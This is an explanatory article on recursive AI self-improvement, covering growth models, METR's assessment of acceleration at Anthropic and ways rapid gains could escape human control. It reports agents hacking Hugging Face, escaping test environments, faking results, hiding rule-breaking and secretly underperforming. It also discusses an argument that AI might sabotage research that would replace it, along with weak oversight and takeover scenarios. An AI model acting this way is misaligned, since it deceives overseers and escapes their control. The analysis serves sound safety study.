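Large training runs can take three months or more. In the 17-month scenario, the first two doublings of efficiency take about eight months together, but the third takes only 2.6 months, which is less than one of these runs. From then on, progress would tend to fall behind the calculated curve.

Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model after its main training run. They can also shorten the runs by training more efficiently, as Eth and Davidson suggest. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner cannot use the same gain to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

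Testing each new version also takes time. Turchin (2018) reports in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. A general system has many more ways to fail, and once it does things that no person can do, there may be no established test for it. Turchin still expects substantial gains, because small improvements to hardware, learning and code can multiply one another.

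Better ideas cannot remove every delay, because ideas still have to be tested. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that always chose the best available idea finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were fast, but needed 902 when each test took 100 times as long. Luuk chose these test times, so the simulation is not evidence of how long real tests take. Luuk also accepts that testing time limits progress less in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

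### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow ever faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that such claims are implausible to begin with and need many excellent reasons to support them. He says it isn't enough to show that this kind of growth is possible or to cite rapid growth so far. Like Sandberg, he points to the world population, whose growth sped up for a long time and then slowed.

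Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns is weaker than it looks, since the chip industry, one of his main examples, had an r of about 5. His demand for stronger evidence is more convincing. The estimates of r are uncertain and extrapolated far beyond the data, and a plausible allowance for compute brings them below 1. Even a reliable estimate above 1 would not show that r stays above 1 while AI improves many thousands of times over. But Thorstad goes too far when he says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Once AI can do the research, the growth equation produces acceleration from fairly ordinary assumptions, which the available estimates do not rule out.

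An intelligence explosion could be worrying without being as extreme as the one Thorstad criticises. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend. If the pace of progress rose tenfold and soon levelled off, that would be consistent with Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration, but people could still lose the ability to follow events, as Ord warns.

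### Which frictions matter most

The need for compute could matter most. With the same r, the loop might accelerate or fade depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and the two estimates of σ give opposite answers. Even with a shortage of compute, slower feedback through chips could continue. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for the software loop by itself, about 65% for the chip technology loop and about 80% for the chip production loop. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a compute bottleneck might only delay an explosion.

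Tasks that are hard to automate are a second possible obstacle. All the calculations of what happens when r is above 1 assume that AI does the research without waiting for people. If people still have to do even a small share of the work, that could limit the gains. Unlike a shortage of chips, though, this obstacle may shrink as models become more capable.

Diminishing returns rank third among the obstacles, although they have received the most attention. If neither compute nor human tasks limit progress, the central estimates mostly favour acceleration. Even if r is a little below 1, a large initial jump could be enough to start an explosion, so r affects how long an explosion lasts more than whether it begins.

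Training time affects how fast progress can go more than whether it accelerates, since progress can accelerate even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to train. Data probably matters least for self-improvement, because so much of AI research can produce its own feedback. But it could matter a great deal for what the resulting AI can do in other fields, since an AI that is brilliant at designing its successor may still have to wait for experiments to learn biology.

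## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had a year or two earlier. But a company could hand nearly all its programming to AI and still gain little speed if its researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. So it matters whether a figure measures AI's share of the work, the output of individual researchers, or the pace at which new models improve. Nearly all the data comes from AI companies themselves.

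### What the companies report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited the company's figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company merged eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had earlier, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity because it ignores the quality of the code.

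Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, tried to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so total output must have risen less than eightfold. But he argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled output. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude has checked his mathematics. Anthropic's own caveat also casts doubt on his assumption about code quality.

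Anthropic also tests its models on research work. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But speeding up a given program is one of the easiest research tasks to score, and a good score is little evidence that a model can choose what to research.

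In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a broader estimate. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate depends on how accurately Claude judges its own contribution. If the models overrate Claude's work, the 26% is too high, and if newer models overrate it more than older ones did, the growth is overstated too.

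OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes it as "making strong progress" towards one.

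### What the staff believe

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them. They said it made them about four times as productive in April 2026 and about 12 times as productive in October. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls and is double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

Such answers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation of the April figure, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee who finishes a program in a quarter of the time may honestly report a fourfold gain without considering the rest of the job.

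Outside reviewers have criticized these surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report as evidence that automated research posed very little danger. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the danger was very low, but only because of other evidence that had emerged since the report. It later called the October polls very weak evidence too, because staff had answered with little thought and making an employee faster does not speed up the whole company by as much.

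### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most informative outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

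METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown at 1.9 times its previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

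The estimate also relies on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. An earlier estimate, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

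METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting human researchers, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

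The doubling applies only to abilities that benchmarks can measure. AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR warns that it could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

No outsider has yet published an assessment like this of another frontier developer. In November, though, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time in the first stage of training. Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed the industry use this to measure pace.

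### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's answer to this question changed several times in 2026. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (Rodriguez), the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development by the time it reaches that threshold.

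In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because, as Benzinga (2026) reports, its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below a twofold speed-up, and that Anthropic wrote that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

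METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public report did not make clear how close the estimate was to that threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

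In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration, and in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In early November the company said in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November and quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

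Anthropic moved from "no sustained doubling" to "threshold met" in two months partly because it had new data, having finished training its strongest internal models in September and October, and partly because it changed the basis for its judgement. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects as well as progress it has observed, and in November it relied on expectations. The change therefore doesn't mean that progress suddenly doubled in those two months. A day before the second amendment, Anthropic had said that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

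Cotra had already concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The conclusion is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the threshold lies in the middle of the plausible range, 1.3 to 3, and a few different choices in the analysis could put Anthropic on either side of it.

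### Compute, jumps and benchmarks

AI companies have kept increasing their spending on compute, which might explain faster progress without any help from AI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised this possibility after Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new class, larger than any previous Claude. If Anthropic had used an unusual amount of compute, progress might slow again once its spending returned to trend. The company might also have tuned the model more heavily to its internal benchmarks.

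Fast growth in compute is not enough to explain a doubling of the pace, because Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before October 2025 and that growth was part of the old pace. The growth itself would have had to speed up. METR had access to figures on training compute and is confident that no such change caused the acceleration. It also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains that any of these could have started the speed-up, but they don't explain why it has lasted. METR's reply to the objection about compute is a good one, but outsiders can't check it because they lack reliable figures for recent models.

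It is harder to tell whether the acceleration is all lasting or partly a one-off jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways with Claude's help. The scores fit a straight line that becomes about 1.9 times as steep in October 2025, but they also fit a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. METR gives reasons to reject a jump with no lasting acceleration, but with so few models it is harder to rule out a jump combined with a smaller lasting acceleration. If both occurred, the present pace would be lower than METR's central estimate, and some of the past year's progress would come from a jump that Anthropic may not be able to repeat.

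### Redactions and the share sale

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, which was about 100 pages long when submitted, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it often could not say what had been removed. The missing material includes most of the reasoning for the 80% estimate and METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

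Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument if METR is right about the acceleration. Still, METR is a competent reviewer, but the redactions leave the public with little means of testing its conclusions.

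Some people are suspicious of the timing of METR's report, which came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Investors would therefore welcome evidence that the loop had begun to work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's warnings as a familiar sales pitch and complains that nobody outside the company can verify its account of its plans.

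But several facts suggest that this isn't simply hype. Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than its private one, and METR criticised it for understating the speed-up. McCandlish says work on the assessment began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. METR depends on donations and took no fee. As Tech Trenches itself accepts, a false statement in a prospectus also carries legal risk. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to discount the figures it produced alone, such as the share of research that Claude leads. It is a weaker reason to discount METR's estimate, although Anthropic supplied the data and chose what the public could see.

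### When AI agents do the research alone

In a small experiment outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do a whole piece of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes how they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

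The original authors knew these questions better than almost anyone, which makes them demanding judges, but they may also have favoured their own approach. Two papers are far too few to give a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted people. McCandlish takes METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

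So AI can do most of the engineering in a research project and still fail to produce research that experts accept. It could still be doubling the pace of progress, because human researchers can choose the questions and discard the bad results, but the self-improvement loop would still depend on people.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

An AI that doubles the pace of research does not necessarily lead to runaway self-improvement. Suppose one model makes research twice as fast as it was without AI. If its successors make it 2.5, 2.75 and then 2.875 times as fast, the gains are shrinking and the pace approaches three times the original. If they instead make it four, eight and then 16 times as fast, each speedup leads to a larger one. The first model has the same effect in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by measuring the speedup at that point.

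Cotra's calculation of how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers gives some idea of what a further doubling of the pace of progress would take. Progress comes from training compute and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from software. Software progress in turn needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old path, tripling software progress takes nine times (3²) as much research labour.

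Under other splits between the contributions of compute and software, Cotra estimates that the speed-up would require about four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff report. But the match is only weak support for her estimate, since METR puts little trust in those polls and her figure is very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If compute and software contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.3, METR's lower figure, would require only about 2.6 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 3, its upper figure, would require 25 times as much.

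By the same arithmetic, a second doubling, to four times the old pace, would require software to contribute seven units. That takes 49 times the original labour, more than five times as much as the first doubling needed, and the figure would be higher if ideas get harder to find. A self-sustaining loop has to keep producing increases of this kind from its own improvements. AI labour might well grow that much, since copies of a model are cheap compared with people and each model is better than the last. But the fact that it has grown enough for one doubling doesn't show that it will grow enough for the next.

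According to METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam has estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is for this to happen. If he is right, AI could go on making research considerably faster without starting runaway self-improvement.

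Both analyses predate METR's assessment, so neither accounts for the scores of Anthropic's newest internal models. Those scores suggest that AI is contributing more than the public models indicated, which is a reason to revisit Naam's estimate. They don't refute it, because Naam estimated how strongly each improvement feeds into the next, whereas METR measured how much faster progress has become over about a year. The feedback is weaker than the doubling suggests if part of the speedup came from a single jump with Mythos, but it could be stronger if the pace has kept climbing with each internal model.

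Some forecasters have extended the trend. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds would bring superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume that the feedback stays strong enough to continue the trend. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a serious one in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its final view.

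## Why might such gains escape human control?

AI could improve quickly and still remain under human control. If Anthropic's models improved ten times as fast as they do now, the company could in principle still test each one, correct its faults and stop when it wanted to. Scribner (2026) notes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself, and that researchers fear rogue agents combined with a lack of human control.

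Researchers have proposed five ways rapid gains could lead to a loss of control. People could lose the ability to check the research, AI systems could pass faults to their successors, and each system could be so far ahead of the last that nobody has time to learn from the weaker ones. AI could also speed up attacks more than defences, or turn a small lead into a decisive one.

### People lose the chance and the skill to check

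Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. The opportunity is already shrinking. An engineer who merges eight times as much code without spending more time on review has an eighth as long to check each line. According to a Korean article, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors, told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor AI agents because human ability falls short. But nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably for oversight, and Chan and colleagues add that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

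The loss of skill is more speculative. Researchers who no longer track down faults in training runs will probably get worse at it, but this could take years to show, and companies could slow it by having staff do some of the work by hand.

Giving a person the final say may not help much. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its even more capable successor is safe.

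Speed also makes ordinary mistakes more likely. According to a Japanese article, @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*, one of Dario Amodei's reasons for slowing down is that rapid retraining gives a company more data to filter, more test environments to isolate and more activity to monitor, so it is more likely to set something up wrongly.

Weak oversight matters more because AI systems don't always do what their developers want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went far outside their assigned task and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.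 The claim that more capable agents could permanently escape their developers' control is still conjecture.

### Faults that pass from one system to the next

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned AI that helps build its successor could pass on those aims, and Ord points out that a single such AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. There is little sign of this so far. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming.

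There is better evidence that a model can pass on a trait by accident. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although the training data never mentioned cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the second model may also pick up related traits. A company that trains new models on the output of old ones could therefore spread a fault that its staff would not find by reading the data.

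*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, however, attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added values and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, the effect might not occur when a company trains a whole new model. A preference for cats is also very different from an aim that would make a system dangerous.

Anthropic has warned that small misalignments could compound over successive generations of AI and become harder to detect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Flags Risks Of Humans Losing Control Over AI Systems*. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found something similar on a small scale. Every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and safety fell further as training continued. *SEABench* (2026) objects that such work compares systems before and after they change themselves, without showing that the changes caused the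 failures. Developers could repeat their safety training with each generation, which might undo some of the damage.

### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

An AI can deliberately pass on its aims only if it can control what its successor will want. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI usually couldn't do this, and would therefore have good reason not to build a successor. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and assumes only that a capable system acts as if it had goals.

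The standard argument for fearing superhuman AI is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that alignment is hard. Salib, a law professor, points out that this argument applies equally to an AI considering whether to build a smarter one.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI and gives it the same goal. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes, they become rivals for the same metal. The first AI could try to avoid this by having both serve a single shared goal, but AI often learns something other than the goal its training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were always scarcer than chests during training, so the program learned to collect every key. When it was later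 given twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all.

An AI trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The first AI would then see its successor as a dangerous failure. The first AI couldn't simply copy its real aims into the successor, because they would be spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Even exact copies of the first AI could become rivals if each aimed to maximise the metal that it bent itself.

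Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to do three things: improve itself, recognise the danger of doing so, and align a successor. An AI that could align its successors before it recognised any danger would never have reason to pause. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability if the AI can influence it, which would give people time to solve alignment first. He argues that if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too.

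The argument has much less force when people direct the research. Salib accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels, including by running millions of human-level copies together, which is close to what Chan and colleagues expect. Current models also do such research when people ask them to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, whose alignment scores then approached those of the released model. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The AI did both without needing further instructions, though the resulting model was weak.

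To slow such research, an AI would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. In some versions, the research would change or replace the model itself, and in others it concerns a different model. Salib's argument suggests that a model would more often undermine research that would change or replace it, but current models do not appear to sabotage research unprompted. Salib imagines AI systems corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code to stop them from building superintelligence, but this sabotage would itself be a loss of control.

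Salib's argument also doesn't cover changes that the system doesn't foresee. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, safety eroded a little with each step of self-training. An AI that makes thousands of small improvements may never recognise that it is creating a dangerous successor. Salib considers accidental improvement less reliable than deliberate research. He also excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger.

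Another difficulty with Salib's argument is that, as he notes, developers tend to retire old models when better ones arrive. An AI that expects to be replaced anyway gains little by refusing to build a successor, and might do better to build one that has some chance of sharing its aims. The argument is therefore a poor reason to expect the loop to stop. It is a better reason to doubt that a misaligned AI could faithfully pass on its aims, although a successor with unpredictable aims is not obviously safer.

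### Less time to learn from weaker systems

People often discover what is wrong with an AI by using it. Conitzer says that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. As long as models are only moderately capable, developers can usually survive such failures and learn from them. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would remove this chance to learn by making the jump between releases much larger. If a company kept its usual release schedule while progress ran ten times as fast, each new model would bring ten times as much progress.

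The Hugging Face incident shows what people can learn from a system that is not yet superhuman. One of its investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That is a guess, since developers could keep the jumps in capability small by releasing models more often. But each model would then be the newest for only a few weeks, and people might not find its faults in that time.

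Lessons from weaker systems may also not apply to much stronger ones. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety charity, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining different outcomes, which he sorts into three levels:

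1. The AI resembles today's but is far better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems, and it mostly stays in the digital world.
2. The AI acts in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in ways that people can understand.
3. The AI thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp. Asking them to judge its plans would be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

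Better cybersecurity would help at the first level but do little at the third. Conitzer does not claim that the third level will happen and allows that the process might fizzle out. He complains that "we do not even have clear frameworks" for thinking about the likely outcomes, and he wants clarity before anyone starts. Anthropic has described a more modest outcome, in which most people's lives still change only as fast as drug trials, elections and other slow processes allow.

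### Attacks may speed up more than defences

AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If AI cut the design time for both from a year to a month, a vaccine that took another year to produce and distribute would still arrive after 13 months. Chan and colleagues warn that the order of advances could make this worse, for instance if models highly capable in biology arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

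It is well established that viruses and vaccines spread differently, but less certain how much AI would help someone create a dangerous virus, or how much a faster improvement loop would add to that help. The balance between attack and defence also varies by field. In cybersecurity both are mostly digital, so AI might speed them up equally, although a defender may still have to wait for an organisation to approve and install a fix. Some advances could favour defence.

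Ord argues more broadly that if AI research sped up and institutions did not, institutions would have to respond to more changes in the same amount of time. Faster research would not give a company's managers more time to deliberate or help society understand events sooner.

### A small lead could become decisive

A rival that is four months behind can usually catch up. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. The rival might still reach each level four months after the leader, but it would be much weaker than the leader at any given moment. Ord thinks this makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

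Chan and colleagues suggest that a state's modest lead in military research could become decisive, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might threaten to attack first. Inside a country, a group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials. Automating government work could also let the group seize power with fewer people's cooperation. In these cases somebody still controls the AI, but the usual checks on them no longer work.

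This is mostly conjecture, because no company or state has yet had such an advantage. Technology also spreads, and Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, though a short lag offers less protection against such an advantage when progress is fast.

Conitzer uses game theory to examine why developers would start a dangerous process. In his model, two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage d to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each has an expected net payoff of 1 − 2d.

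- If d is below ½, both do best by starting, and both benefit.
- If d is between ½ and 1, each still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If d is above 1, starting harms even the developer that does it, so neither has reason to start.

The result changes if one process is as dangerous as two, perhaps because either every such process would end in disaster or none would. With d above 1, neither developer has reason to start as long as it expects the other to wait. But a developer that expects the other to start does better by starting too, because the danger is there anyway. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable, each of whom lights candles because the other does. He finds this absurd and thinks they should be able to agree not to light them. "Our rivals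 will do it anyway" is therefore a good reason to start only if a developer's own process adds less damage than benefit, and nobody knows how to measure that.

### Can safety research keep pace?

AI might speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. The best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked teams of five AI agents to fix one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and used the scores to choose what to try next. For all ten failures, their top method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

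Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid that they had broken the rules.

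Work on these failures was suitable for automation because benchmarks could measure them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of safety research cannot be tested so directly. A capability researcher can train a model, test it and adjust the method, but a safety researcher cannot give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Safety researchers have to study safer substitutes, such as weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful one.

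Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that it could fail even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would, and copies of the same model are likely to share them. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if they share a blind spot, it is one in ten. People might discover the error only after deploying a misaligned AI, whereas in most fields later work would expose it.

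This argument is largely theoretical, and people can still catch many of the errors that current models make. But it points to a real gap in the evidence. Chen and colleagues show that AI can quickly fix known faults when a benchmark can score the result, but not that it can judge whether a much more capable system is safe, which people would most need to know during an intelligence explosion.

Conitzer welcomes AI's help with alignment but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. If people hand over all alignment research to an AI, building that AI is their last alignment work, and they have to get it right without knowing what will follow. @IT reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the company has not yet established a plan for aligning superintelligence. Safety research could therefore accelerate as much as capability research and still not finish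 in time. A developer would also have to give safety research enough compute and AI labour, which the developer could otherwise use to stay ahead of its rivals.

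## Why do some researchers say the risk is poorly understood?

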